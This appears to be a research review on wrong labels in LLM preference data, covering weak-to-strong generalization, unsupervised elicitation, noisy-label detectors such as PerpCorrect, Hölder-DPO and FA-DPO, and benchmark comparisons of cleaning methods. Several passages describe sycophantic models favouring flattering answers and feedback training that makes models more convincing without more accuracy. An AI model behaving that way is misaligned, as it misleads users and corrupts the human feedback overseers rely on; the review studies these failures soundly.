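The most direct way to find out is to have experts judge the disagreements. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, did this with four datasets that label whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They averaged the answers of four language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B, over several prompts, and compared the result with the existing labels on 160 examples from each dataset. Two of the researchers then judged the disputed examples without seeing the label or the models' answer, and discussed those they disagreed on.

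| Dataset | Examples in dispute | Label wrong | Models wrong | Share of disputes in which the label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 22.5% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 13.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 9.4% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 16.3% | 28% |

The label was more likely than the model to be wrong in only one of the four datasets, but it was wrong often enough in all four that it would have been a mistake to assume the error was the model's. The models' confidence helped to tell the cases apart. When they gave the opposite answer more than 95% probability, the label was wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

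Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's measured accuracy from 73% to 83%. The formula for q, with the average error rate of 13% across the four datasets, predicts about 81%, which is reasonably close. However, the experts examined only disputed examples, so any error the models shared with the labels still counts as correct.

These are not preference pairs, and whether a summary contradicts its source is a clearer question than which of two answers is better. The models date from 2023 and 2024. Stronger ones would probably be right more often when they disagree with the labels in these datasets, but we can't infer from that how they would do on questions of taste.

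### Where models have been right

A model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a weak model on correct labels, then trained a much stronger model on the weak model's labels for new examples. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. This rose to nearly 80% when the loss also rewarded the strong model for confident predictions, even where they contradicted the weak labels.

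If a student is more accurate than its labels, q is greater than 1 − ε, so the label is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a stronger result for regression, where models predict numbers instead of choosing between options. Under its assumptions, the student's true error is lower than the weak model's by at least the student's misfit, which is how much it disagrees with the weak labels, measured as error. If the weak model's error is 0.30 and the student's misfit is 0.10, the student's true error is at most 0.20.

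The usual explanation is that pretraining has already taught the strong model the relevant concepts, so the labels only have to indicate which one to use. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) makes this assumption in its mathematical account of how reward models learn. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that, when labels are scarce, a pretrained model is the best practical source of priors because it has learned from the largest available sample of data.

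This advantage seems smallest on preference data. Burns and colleagues found particularly poor generalization on the comparisons OpenAI used to train reward models for ChatGPT. Newer experiments by Le and colleagues are a little more encouraging. With the simplest training method, the student beat its weak teacher on the teacher's own dataset in nine of twelve combinations of model family and dataset. The differences were modest, from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.9.

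Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no outside labels in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of labels that is coherent as a whole according to a pretrained model. It starts with a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most likely given all the others, and repairs contradictions, such as A being better than B and B better than A. It keeps the change if the labels become easier to predict from one another with fewer contradictions, and otherwise usually rejects it.

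They tested this on preference pairs from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, using the majority vote of four people as the right answer. Llama 3.1 70B reached 68.0% accuracy when it trained on its own labels and 65.5% when it trained on labels from one human annotator per pair. The gap is small, but it suggests that the model's labels were at least as good as a single person's. Pretrained models are far better than people at telling whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, and on that task the method reached 80% accuracy and human annotators 60%.

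Accuracy depended heavily on how the model was asked for its opinion. Simply prompting the same pretrained models for an answer gave about 50% accuracy on the Alpaca pairs and 60% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The method raised TruthfulQA accuracy to 90.9%. Measuring q by simple prompting would have suggested that the model's opinion was useless.

The researchers also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, using a reward model trained without human labels. This assistant scored about the same overall as one trained with production-quality human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower scores for math and code. However, the scores came from another Anthropic reward model, which may favor the same kinds of responses as the label-free one.

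AI critics have also found flaws in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless, according to 2024 work cited in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025). But a flaw in one response doesn't show that the preference label is wrong, since the other response may be worse.

### Where labels have been right

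Labels are most valuable when they contain information that the model can't get elsewhere. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with a deliberately arbitrary preference, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than guessing, because nothing in pretraining suggests that good poems mention the sun. A developer's house style or a company's policy can be just as arbitrary to the model. A model's disagreement with such a label is no evidence that the label is wrong.

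Good human labels can also be better than a model's own on questions of fact and reasoning. When Wen and colleagues trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet on 5,000 pairs, the human labels gave better average results than the model's own. Most of their reward models did little better than chance on two of the hardest test sets, difficult chat comparisons and math, but the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. For the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model's own labels were slightly better, so human labels do not necessarily become less useful as models become more capable.

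Some labels are meant to correct something the model has learned, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user or another person in the conversation even when they are wrong. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) took math problems that each had one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a note to the prompt saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most of the methods they tried for getting answers from Llama 3.1 8B without labels for the task lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

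The same thing happened with other conspicuous features. When the team asked whether statements by politicians were true, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When they asked whether comments were sexually explicit, most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness. These tests involved a small model and mostly didn't use preference pairs, but they show how a model's consistent errors can look like confident judgments.

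Suppose a user insists that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The chosen response explains that it isn't, and the rejected one agrees and adds some impressive detail. If a model favors the rejected response, its known bias toward agreement explains the disagreement, and the label need not be wrong. The label would be more suspect if the chosen response were the flattering one and the model still preferred the correction. It therefore helps to check whether the response the model favors is also longer, more agreeable or more confident.

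The case for trusting the label over the model is weaker than it first appears when the question involves a common misconception. Models learn from text that repeats popular errors, and simple prompting did badly on TruthfulQA. But Wen and colleagues reached 90.9% without labels, close to the 92.0% they got by training on correct ones. Labels from GPT-4o, which had been through extensive preference training, gave only 81.9%. The pretrained model apparently had the knowledge to answer these questions, and the main difficulty was eliciting it.

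Refusals of harmful requests raise a similar issue. A reference model trained on thousands of helpful answers may well give a compliant response a higher log-probability than a refusal. The label is meant to change that, so the model's likelihoods are poor evidence against it. Yet the Claude assistant trained without human labels scored higher on safety than the one trained with them. A pretrained model may identify the safer answer when prompted to compare the two, even if it is more likely to write the other.

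A model's confidence is also a poor guide to whether a question has a right answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to math problems with political claims that express values, such as opinions on how society should work. The scores for the political claims were nearly as extreme as those for the math, when ideally they would have clustered in the middle. A judge that behaves this way on preference pairs would disagree with labels on contested pairs as confidently as it disagrees with mistaken labels.

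### Where both are wrong

People often reward answers that merely look good, as Anthropic's crowd workers did with answers containing broken web links. Canavan and colleagues cite work showing that training on human feedback can make a model more convincing to people without making it more accurate. If annotators are swayed by confident or flattering answers, a reward model trained on their labels will learn to prefer those answers.

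In the Great Wall example, the annotator might mark the flattering answer as better because they believe the claim or like the friendlier response. A sycophantic model will also rank that answer higher, so a filter that looks for disagreement between the model and the label will miss the mislabeled pair. The pair will also look easy, because its loss falls quickly.

A model biased toward flattering responses will disagree with careful annotators who correctly reject them and agree with careless annotators who wrongly accept them. A developer who removes every pair on which the model and the label disagree will therefore discard these correct labels and keep the wrong ones. Having someone check the facts might solve this, as might using a judge whose mistakes have a different cause.

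### A test with unreliable supervision

Ye and colleagues tested labels from a supervisor weaker than the model being trained. In one experiment, the small model Gemma 2B wrote solutions to grade-school math problems, and the larger Mistral 7B learned to imitate them. Mistral became more accurate than the solutions it had learned from. Another version of Gemma 2B then compared pairs of Mistral's answers, and the researchers trained on those labels with DPO.

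The DPO training made the model worse with each round. With only the 15% of labels that the small model was most confident about, accuracy fell from 35.9% after the first round to 34.1% after the fourth. Training on all the labels gave an accuracy of 32% after one round. DPO did improve the model when the researchers replaced the small model's labels with reliably correct ones, so the labels were at least a large part of the problem.

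Ye and colleagues also tried two versions of DPO designed for data with randomly flipped labels. These finished at 35.3% and 33.9%, so one helped a little and the other not at all. They suggest the methods struggled because the small model's mistakes were systematic. Many of its wrong labels probably shared a cause, such as the same faulty reasoning, and pushed training in the same direction instead of canceling out.

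A higher β, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model, limited the damage from wrong labels. But it also stopped the policy from unlearning mistakes it had learned from imitating bad solutions. A low β worked best when the labels were reliable.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to repair the example answers instead of training on the comparisons directly. It trains two models, each on half of the examples, and has each write new answers for the half it hasn't seen, because a model tends to repeat errors from its own training examples. The weak supervisor then compares each new answer with the old one. The new answers it prefers can replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round. Finally, a fresh copy of the pretrained model trains on the revised examples.

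With the same small supervisor, accuracy rose from 36.5% after the first round to 37.9% after the fourth. The method also beat DPO in three other combinations of models and tasks, with tasks that included writing database queries and following instructions safely. The differences were only a few points, and no model had more than 70 billion parameters.

The team repeated the comparison with people, who had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. In over 20% of cases, they were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. For example, one person described a "random forest", a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps, and another person replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement beat DPO here too, although DPO with a low β improved at first before leveling off.

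The researchers also tried replacing 15% of the examples in each round with the model's own answers, without asking the weak supervisor. Performance fell in all four settings, even though the models were on average more accurate than the examples they had learned from. Performance had improved when the researchers asked the weak supervisor about each case, even though its judgments were unreliable. This experiment replaced written answers rather than reversing preference labels, and repeated training on a model's own output can cause problems of its own. Still, the result is a reason for caution about overruling labels simply because the model is more accurate on average.

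## How well do noisy-label detectors find wrong preference labels?

Detectors find most wrong labels when researchers plant them at random in clean data. It is much less certain how well detectors find annotators' real mistakes, because few preference datasets have trusted labels to check against.

### An idea from classification

Most detectors rely on the observation that neural networks trained on partly wrong labels fit the correct examples early and only gradually overfit to the errors, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes it. The usual explanation is that correct labels share patterns. Thousands of correctly labeled cat photos push a network in the same direction, while one cat labeled "truck" pushes it in a direction that no other photo supports. The network can reduce its loss on that photo only by memorizing it, which takes longer.

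In small-loss selection, the developer trains the model for a while, then keeps the examples with a low loss and drops the rest, on the theory that a persistently high loss suggests a wrong label.

Confident learning is a more careful version of the same idea. The developer splits the dataset into parts and gets predictions for each part from a model trained on the others, so that no prediction comes from a model that has memorized the example. The developer then sets a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labeled with it. A photo labeled "cat" is likely mislabeled if its predicted probability of being a truck exceeds the truck threshold. Counting such cases for each pair of classes gives an estimate of how often annotators confuse one class with another.

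Much of this doesn't help with preference pairs. The only classes are "the first response is better" and "the second response is better", and the order of the responses is arbitrary. The two thresholds should therefore be about equal, and the table of confusions reduces to a single flip rate. If held-out models give the recorded labels an average probability of 0.65, the method flags every pair for which they give the opposite label a probability above 0.65. It can't adjust for errors being more common on, say, long technical answers. Wang and colleagues at Fudan University tried traditional noisy-label methods on preference data and judged them a poor fit because most assume that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the example.

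A hard but correct pair can also have a high loss if it contains information that few other pairs contain, or if it contradicts a simpler pattern in the data. If most chosen responses in a dataset are long, a pair that correctly prefers "No, it is now 4% lower" to three fluent but wrong paragraphs will have a high loss for much the same reason as a mislabeled pair. Suppose that in a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the 2,000 with the highest loss are 1,000 mislabeled pairs and 1,000 hard but correct ones. Dropping all 2,000 removes every error, but it also removes the 1,000 correct pairs from which the model could have learned the most. Xu and colleagues note that small-loss methods can discard correct examples in this way.

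The filter also misses wrong labels that share a cause, such as annotators favoring confident answers, because a network can learn that pattern early. Some researchers track each example throughout training instead of relying on its loss at one point. They use measures such as the area under the margin or the number of times the model forgets the example.

### Ten reward models and GPT-4

In the most influential study of wrong labels in real preference data, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They used Anthropic's data of about 170,000 comparisons, setting aside a tenth for validation. Each model saw the same pairs in a different random order. For every pair, they subtracted the rejected response's reward from the chosen one's and averaged this margin over the ten models.

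The average was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the models had trained on those pairs and labels. But the ten models differed only in the order of their data, so their results are far from independent.

To check the margins, Wang and colleagues sorted the held-out validation pairs into groups of 500 and asked GPT-4 which response in each pair was better.

| Average margin of the group | How often GPT-4 agreed with the label |
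|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% |

So when the reward models strongly reject a label, GPT-4 usually rejects it too. The 16.4% agreement rate covers only the lowest-margin group, which is about 3% of the roughly 17,000 validation pairs, and shouldn't be applied to the whole quarter with negative margins. If agreement rose steadily from 16% to 54% across that quarter, GPT-4 would reject about 65% of its labels, or 16% of the whole dataset. GPT-4 also has its own preferences, some of which the reward models may share. In the near-zero group, GPT-4 agrees with the label only slightly more often than chance, as one would expect if the pairs were contested.

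Wang and colleagues next split the training data into ten equal groups by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest-margin groups did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. The other models did well, though the one trained on the highest-margin group was not the best. That group included easy pairs, such as one response that refused to give out a singer's home address and another that supplied one. Training loss on this group soon fell to almost zero, and the team suspected that the model was learning superficial patterns.

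When they reversed the labels of the bottom 20% and trained on those pairs again, validation accuracy improved markedly. They took this as confirmation that the labels had been wrong.

The experiment shows that most labels in the bottom 20% go against the majority view, but it can't show how many of those labels careful judges would reverse. The team had selected these pairs because their labels contradicted what the reward models had learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on these pairs learns roughly the opposite of the usual pattern, so it will do badly on a validation set that follows the usual pattern, even if nobody made a mistake and the labels were honest votes for the less popular response. Reversing the labels replaces them with the reward models' predictions, so a new model trained on the reversed labels will do about as well as the reward models.

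The choice of validation set also matters, because GPT-4 had cleaned the one used in these analyses. For the full training runs, Wang and colleagues reported results on three sets: the original human labels, GPT-4's labels, and the pairs on which the two agreed. On the original labels, ordinary training did better than the corrected versions until it peaked at around 4,500 steps. On the other two sets, the corrected versions were steadier and did better overall. The team concluded that ordinary training was overfitting to noise in the human labels. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if Anthropic's crowd workers had consistent preferences that GPT-4 didn't share.

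Some evidence came from outside the validation sets. Reinforcement learning was more stable with the corrected reward models, and GPT-4 judged the resulting assistants clearly better on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The gain on ordinary requests for help was smaller.

### Three ways to identify a reversed label

Later methods try to find reversed labels without training ten reward models. They differ mostly in where they get reliable information about the data.

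PerpCorrect, the method Kong, Xu and colleagues introduce in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, relies on a few dozen pairs that people have checked by hand. It scores each preference pair by the log-perplexity of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Log-perplexity is the average negative log-probability per token, so a positive score means that the chosen response is less likely under the model. An ordinary model's scores did not separate correct labels from reversed ones. Both were mixed together in a single hump around zero, which fits the other evidence that likelihood is a poor measure of quality.

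The method therefore works in several steps:

1. Train a copy of the model with DPO on about 50 checked pairs. The scores of the unchecked pairs begin to separate into two overlapping humps.
2. Fit two bell curves to the scores. Reversing a label changes the sign of its score, so the curves are mirror images, and their relative sizes give an estimate of the flip rate.
3. Add the most extreme pairs from both ends to the training set, after reversing the ones that look mislabeled, and train the copy again. Repeat this for several rounds, taking a slightly larger share of the data each time.
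4. Keep the round in which the curves overlap least, and reverse the label of every pair on the suspicious side of the point where they cross.

The paper's introduction, method section and pseudocode all give the last comparison backwards. They mark pairs with low scores for reversal, although by the paper's definition high scores suggest a wrong label. The process roughly doubled training time, from 12 to 24 hours.

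*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, which needs no pairs with checked labels. It changes the loss so that labels that strongly conflict with the model's preferences have almost no effect on training, then uses the trained model to find those labels. Ordinary DPO gives a pair with DPO margin m a weight of σ(−m). Hölder-DPO multiplies this weight by σ(m)^γ, where γ is usually 2.

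| DPO margin m | Ordinary DPO weight | Weight with the extra factor, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.002 |

Statisticians call a method "redescending" if the influence of an example falls back to zero as the example becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that their loss has this property and that DPO and four of its variants, three of them designed for noisy labels, do not.

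Another formula estimates the flip rate from the trained model's values of σ(m). If the estimate is 20%, the method flags the 20% of pairs with the lowest values. The estimate assumes that a correct model would give reversed labels a probability close to zero, which is reasonable when one response is clearly better. But if 73% of people prefer one response, a correct model would give the reversed label a probability of 0.27, and if people are evenly split, it would give either label 0.5.

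The extra factor also depends only on m, so it suppresses a hard but correct pair as strongly as a mislabeled one with the same m. A model trained this way may never learn from a correct label that contradicts the rest of its training data.

Xu and colleagues' FA-DPO estimates a separate flip probability ε for each pair. Its inputs are the average of and difference between the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities and DPO-implied rewards. None of these depends on which response the annotator chose, so they can show that annotators often get this kind of pair wrong, but not that this particular label is wrong. Evidence about the particular label comes from the policy's own preference.

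If p = σ(m) is the policy's probability for the recorded preference, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]

The two terms cover the two ways a label can arise: either the annotator's true preference survived, or something reversed it. The weight in the gradient becomes

(1 − p) × (1 − 2ε)p / [(1 − 2ε)p + ε]

When ε is 0, this is the ordinary DPO weight. At 0.5 the weight is zero, which effectively discards the pair, and above 0.5 it is negative, so training pushes toward the rejected response. For a pair with p at 0.05, raising ε from 0 to 0.2 cuts the weight from 0.95 to 0.12. Even moderate doubt about a label therefore greatly reduces the pair's weight if the policy also disagrees with the label.

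Training begins with a period of ordinary DPO because the accuracy of the flip probabilities depends on the quality of the policy. It then alternates between updating the policy and updating the flip probabilities. In one test with 20% of labels reversed, adding the initial DPO period raised accuracy from 85.0% to 98.6%.

### How many planted errors they find

All three teams tested their methods by reversing labels in the training data. Kong and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured success mainly by how well the final model ranked test pairs. The table shows their results with 40% of training labels reversed.

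| Method | Dataset | Model | Ordinary DPO | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerpCorrect | Golden HH | Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 94.9% |
| PerpCorrect | OpenAssistant | Phi-2 | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| FA-DPO | Golden HH | Pythia 1B | 58.6% | 98.8% |
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback | Pythia 1B | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| FA-DPO | UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% | 78.9% |

On Golden HH, FA-DPO recovered nearly all the accuracy that ordinary DPO had with no labels reversed. PerpCorrect depended on its checked pairs but didn't need many. With 40% of labels reversed, accuracy was 81.4% with ten checked pairs, 95.4% with 50 and 96.0% with 200.

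High accuracy after training doesn't show how many reversed labels a method found, or how many correct ones it reversed by mistake. Kong and colleagues don't report either number. Xu and colleagues compared FA-DPO's flip probabilities with the probabilities they had used to plant the errors and found a correlation of 0.935.

Fujisawa and colleagues had GPT-2 write continuations of film reviews, ranked them with a sentiment classifier, and reversed 40% of the labels. They report precision, the share of flagged pairs whose labels had been reversed. Recall, the share of reversed labels that were flagged, equals precision times the share of pairs flagged, divided by the 40% flip rate.

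| γ | Estimated flip rate (true rate 40%) | Precision | Recall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 64% | 40% |
| 2 | 24% | 93% | 55% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% | 86% |
| 8 | 44% | 79% | 86% |

With the default γ of 2, nearly every flag was right, but the method missed almost half of the errors. With γ at 6, it found most of the errors but wrongly flagged more correct pairs. A developer who didn't know the true flip rate would have no obvious way to choose between these settings. On this task, the estimated flip rate was accurate up to about 20% and then leveled off. On Golden HH, both the estimate and the precision were nearly perfect.

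### Why planted errors are easier to find

These tests are easier than cleaning real data in several ways, starting with the datasets. Golden HH is a version of Anthropic's data in which GPT-4 answers replace low-quality ones. The gap between chosen and rejected responses is so wide that Pythia 1B, a very small model, reached 98.9% accuracy with ordinary DPO and no planted errors, compared with 68.2% on UltraFeedback. A detector can do very well on Golden HH by learning to recognize GPT-4's style and flagging pairs in which the GPT-4 answer is marked as rejected.

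Researchers often removed any close pairs from the original data first. Fujisawa and colleagues kept only film-review pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1. Before planting errors in UltraFeedback, Xu and colleagues dropped every pair whose quality scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100. They reasonably wanted to avoid planting errors in data that already had many, which would make the results hard to interpret. But real annotators presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs.

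The rows below give a rough calculation of how much this could matter, using a hypothetical detector that is 95% accurate on clear pairs and 60% accurate on close ones, and that flags any label that differs from its own prediction. The first row has 500 clear pairs with 100 labels reversed at random. The second adds 500 close pairs and has 200 wrong labels, 180 of them on close pairs. In the third, half of the errors on close pairs come from a bias that the detector shares, so it never flags those labels.

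| Dataset | Wrong labels found | Correct labels flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs, random errors | 95 of 100 | 20 | 83% |
| Clear and close pairs, errors mostly on close ones | 127 of 200 | 152 | 46% |
| The same, with shared bias | 73 of 200 | 152 | 32% |

The detector is equally capable in all three rows. Researchers testing it on the first dataset would report excellent detection, but a developer using it on the third would discard two correct labels for every wrong one.

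Planting more errors also makes the methods look better. If a model is right about 90% of pairs and the flip rate is 40%, the label is wrong in 86% of their disagreements. With a flip rate of 10%, it's wrong in only half of them. Most of the large gains come from tests with 30% or 40% of labels reversed. PerpCorrect raised accuracy on the OpenAssistant data by 16 points at a 40% flip rate, but by only 4 points at 10%.

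Randomly planted errors also tend to cancel out, unlike the systematic mistakes of the weak supervisor that Ye and colleagues tested.

Xu and colleagues made their planted errors depend on the pair, which is more realistic than flipping labels at random. However, they generated the errors with the same kind of formula that FA-DPO uses to detect them. They restricted the detector to the two length features to imitate one that doesn't know the real cause, but its predictions still explained 87% of the variation in the true flip probabilities. Length alone must therefore have determined most of the planted errors. Misleading citations and flattery may be much harder to capture in a few numbers.

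Xu and colleagues also ran FA-DPO on UltraFeedback without adding label errors, so any benefit had to come from handling the dataset's own noise. Accuracy on clear test pairs rose from 68.2% with ordinary DPO to 73.1%, but the share of comparisons won against the starting model barely changed, from 67.0% to 66.9%. The method helped the model rank existing responses, but there was no sign that it helped the model write better ones.

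### Cleaning real datasets

When Fujisawa and colleagues ran Hölder-DPO on Anthropic's original data, it estimated a flip rate of about 25%, which matches the share of pairs with negative margins in the experiment with ten reward models. Neither figure shows that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because honest disagreement could produce the same number. If every pair had the same true margin and nobody made mistakes, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers would mean that about 75% of votes went to the more popular response. A model that always picked the more popular response would then disagree with about a quarter of the labels.

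The flagged pairs also didn't look like simple label reversals. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of them and repeatedly found prompts that a model should refuse, with two responses that both complied. Neither label would be right for such a pair, so reversing the label wouldn't fix it. After the flagged pairs were removed, every training method they tried won more comparisons judged by GPT-4, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data beat Hölder-DPO on the original data.

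Yeh and Li's PrefCleanBench is the broadest comparison of cleaning methods. It applies 13 methods to four real datasets with no planted errors, trains Llama 3 8B with DPO on each cleaned version, and scores the trained model's responses with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average reward after removing the flagged pairs or reversing their labels. Scores are comparable only within a column.

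| Who flags the pair | Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no cleaning) | – | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o | Remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o | Reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward models trained on the same data | Remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward models trained on the same data | Reverse | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
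| Majority of six public reward models | Remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six public reward models | Reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six public reward models | Remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six public reward models | Reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. Following Wang and colleagues, Yeh and Li trained reward models on the same data, but used eight models instead of ten. Reversing the pairs these models flagged had looked very effective in the original experiment, but here it lowered the average reward on three datasets and barely changed it on UltraFeedback, even though Yeh and Li tried four shares of the data, from 10% to 40%, and reported the best result.

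Removing flagged pairs helped, but that doesn't prove the detectors were finding wrong labels. Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by a majority vote of six reward models. Many had poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and requests for product descriptions with no product data, and the responses were often generic or made up. Some of the flagged labels were correct, which helps explain why reversing flagged labels did harm. GPT-4o and the majority vote mostly differed on pairs of similar quality, including pairs in which both responses were harmful. GPT-4o had to choose one response, so it kept about half of these pairs, while the six reward models tended to disagree with each other and flag more of them.

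One of the other methods doesn't use the preference labels. It measures a prompt's complexity by how many topics and intentions a tagging model assigns to it, and keeps the 6,000 most complex prompts. It scored 6.72 on Anthropic's data and 7.03 on PKU-SafeRLHF, better than removing the pairs that GPT-4o flagged. At least part of the benefit of cleaning therefore seems to come from better prompts.

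Some of the scores are hard to interpret. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six reward models rejected cut the average reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority rejected raised it to 8.48. Label quality can't easily explain this, because a pair that all six reject should be more likely to be mislabeled than one that only four reject. The table also doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs, and the reward model that scores the responses may favor the same kinds of responses as the six that voted.

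Results also varied with the model being trained. Majority removal raised the average reward for all five base models on Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF, but lowered it in five of ten cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Removing more pairs did not reliably help. When the filters used reward models trained on UltraFeedback itself, the average reward fell from 4.11 with no cleaning to 3.99 with 10% of pairs removed and 3.73 with 40% removed, apparently because the filters were discarding useful pairs.

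### Upweighting or discarding a flagged pair

Detection results give little support for upweighting a pair just because a well-trained model strongly disagrees with its label. In Anthropic's data, GPT-4 agreed with the label in only about one in six of the pairs where disagreement was most extreme, and ordinary DPO already gives such pairs nearly the maximum weight. Upweighting would make more sense if someone had confirmed the label, since the pair would then show something the model hasn't learned. A low detector score can't confirm the label, because mislabeled pairs and hard but correct pairs both get low scores.

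The case for discarding suspect pairs is stronger than the case for reversing their labels, but narrower. A mistaken removal loses one useful pair, while a mistaken reversal adds a wrong label to the dataset. Removal also deals with bad prompts and with pairs in which both responses are poor. The best-supported method removes pairs that most of a group of different reward models score contrary to their labels, but even that didn't help consistently on two of the four datasets. There is much less support for deleting a quarter of a dataset because its estimated flip rate is 25%.

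Developers can check a detector on their own data with fairly little work by having careful judges re-label 100 randomly chosen flagged pairs without seeing the original labels. If 60 of the original labels turn out to be wrong, the true share of wrong labels among all flagged pairs is probably between 50% and 70%. Re-labeling a second sample, drawn from the pairs the detector didn't flag, would help estimate how many errors it misses. Both Fujisawa et al. and Yeh and Li read flagged pairs by hand, but neither team reports what share of the labels was wrong.

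## What do training dynamics reveal about suspect pairs?

Training dynamics are the changes in a model's predictions for each example during training. Unlike a single snapshot, they show whether a prediction that conflicts with a label keeps conflicting with it. A pair that the model fits using general patterns might therefore look different from one it has to memorize, though the difference is hard to see in practice. Wrong labels are concentrated among the pairs a model learns last, but many correctly labeled pairs are also learned late.

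### Confidence and variability

The best-known way to summarize these histories comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on four datasets of language questions, and recorded the probability it gave each example's label after every epoch (one pass through the training data). For E epochs with probabilities p₁ to p_E,

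confidence μ = (p₁ + … + p_E) / E

variability s = √{[(p₁ − μ)² + … + (p_E − μ)²] / E}

Confidence is the mean probability the model gives an example's label during training, and variability is the standard deviation of that probability. Plotting one against the other gives a map with three regions. Most examples are easy to learn, with high confidence and low variability. Hard-to-learn examples have low confidence and low variability, because the model consistently gives the label a low probability. Ambiguous examples have high variability.

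One of the four datasets, WinoGrande, resembles preference data because each question has exactly two possible answers. In one hard-to-learn example, the model has to work out who was careless, given that Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the label is "Amy" rather than "Cynthia".

To test whether low confidence indicates a wrong label, Swayamdipta and colleagues reversed 1% of the WinoGrande labels and retrained the model. The reversed examples moved toward low confidence, and some moved toward higher variability. A simple classifier that used only confidence then separated reversed labels from untouched ones perfectly, while one that used only variability did much worse. The test was easy because they had reversed only examples from the easy-to-learn region, where a wrong label stands out most.

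On the original data, the classifier flagged 31 of about 40,000 WinoGrande examples and about 15,000 of 500,000 in SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Two of the researchers then relabeled samples without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabeled or too ambiguous to answer, compared with 13% of the unflagged ones. In SNLI the figures were 76% and 4%. (The team describes sampling 50 flagged examples from each dataset, which is hard to square with a total of 31 in WinoGrande.)

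The flags were therefore informative, but in WinoGrande they missed nearly all the problem examples. If 13% of the unflagged examples had problems, the classifier missed about 5,000 and found around 20. The figures also combine wrong labels with questions that have no clear answer, so they don't show how many labels a developer should reverse. On SNLI examples with several human votes, the model's confidence was usually low where people disagreed. Once confidence was known, variability added little information about human agreement.

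### Training on each region

Swayamdipta and colleagues also trained new models, each on a third of the data. The table gives the models' accuracy on held-out WinoGrande questions and on other researchers' older test of the same skill.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Older test |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| A random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| The third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
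| The hardest-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| The most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

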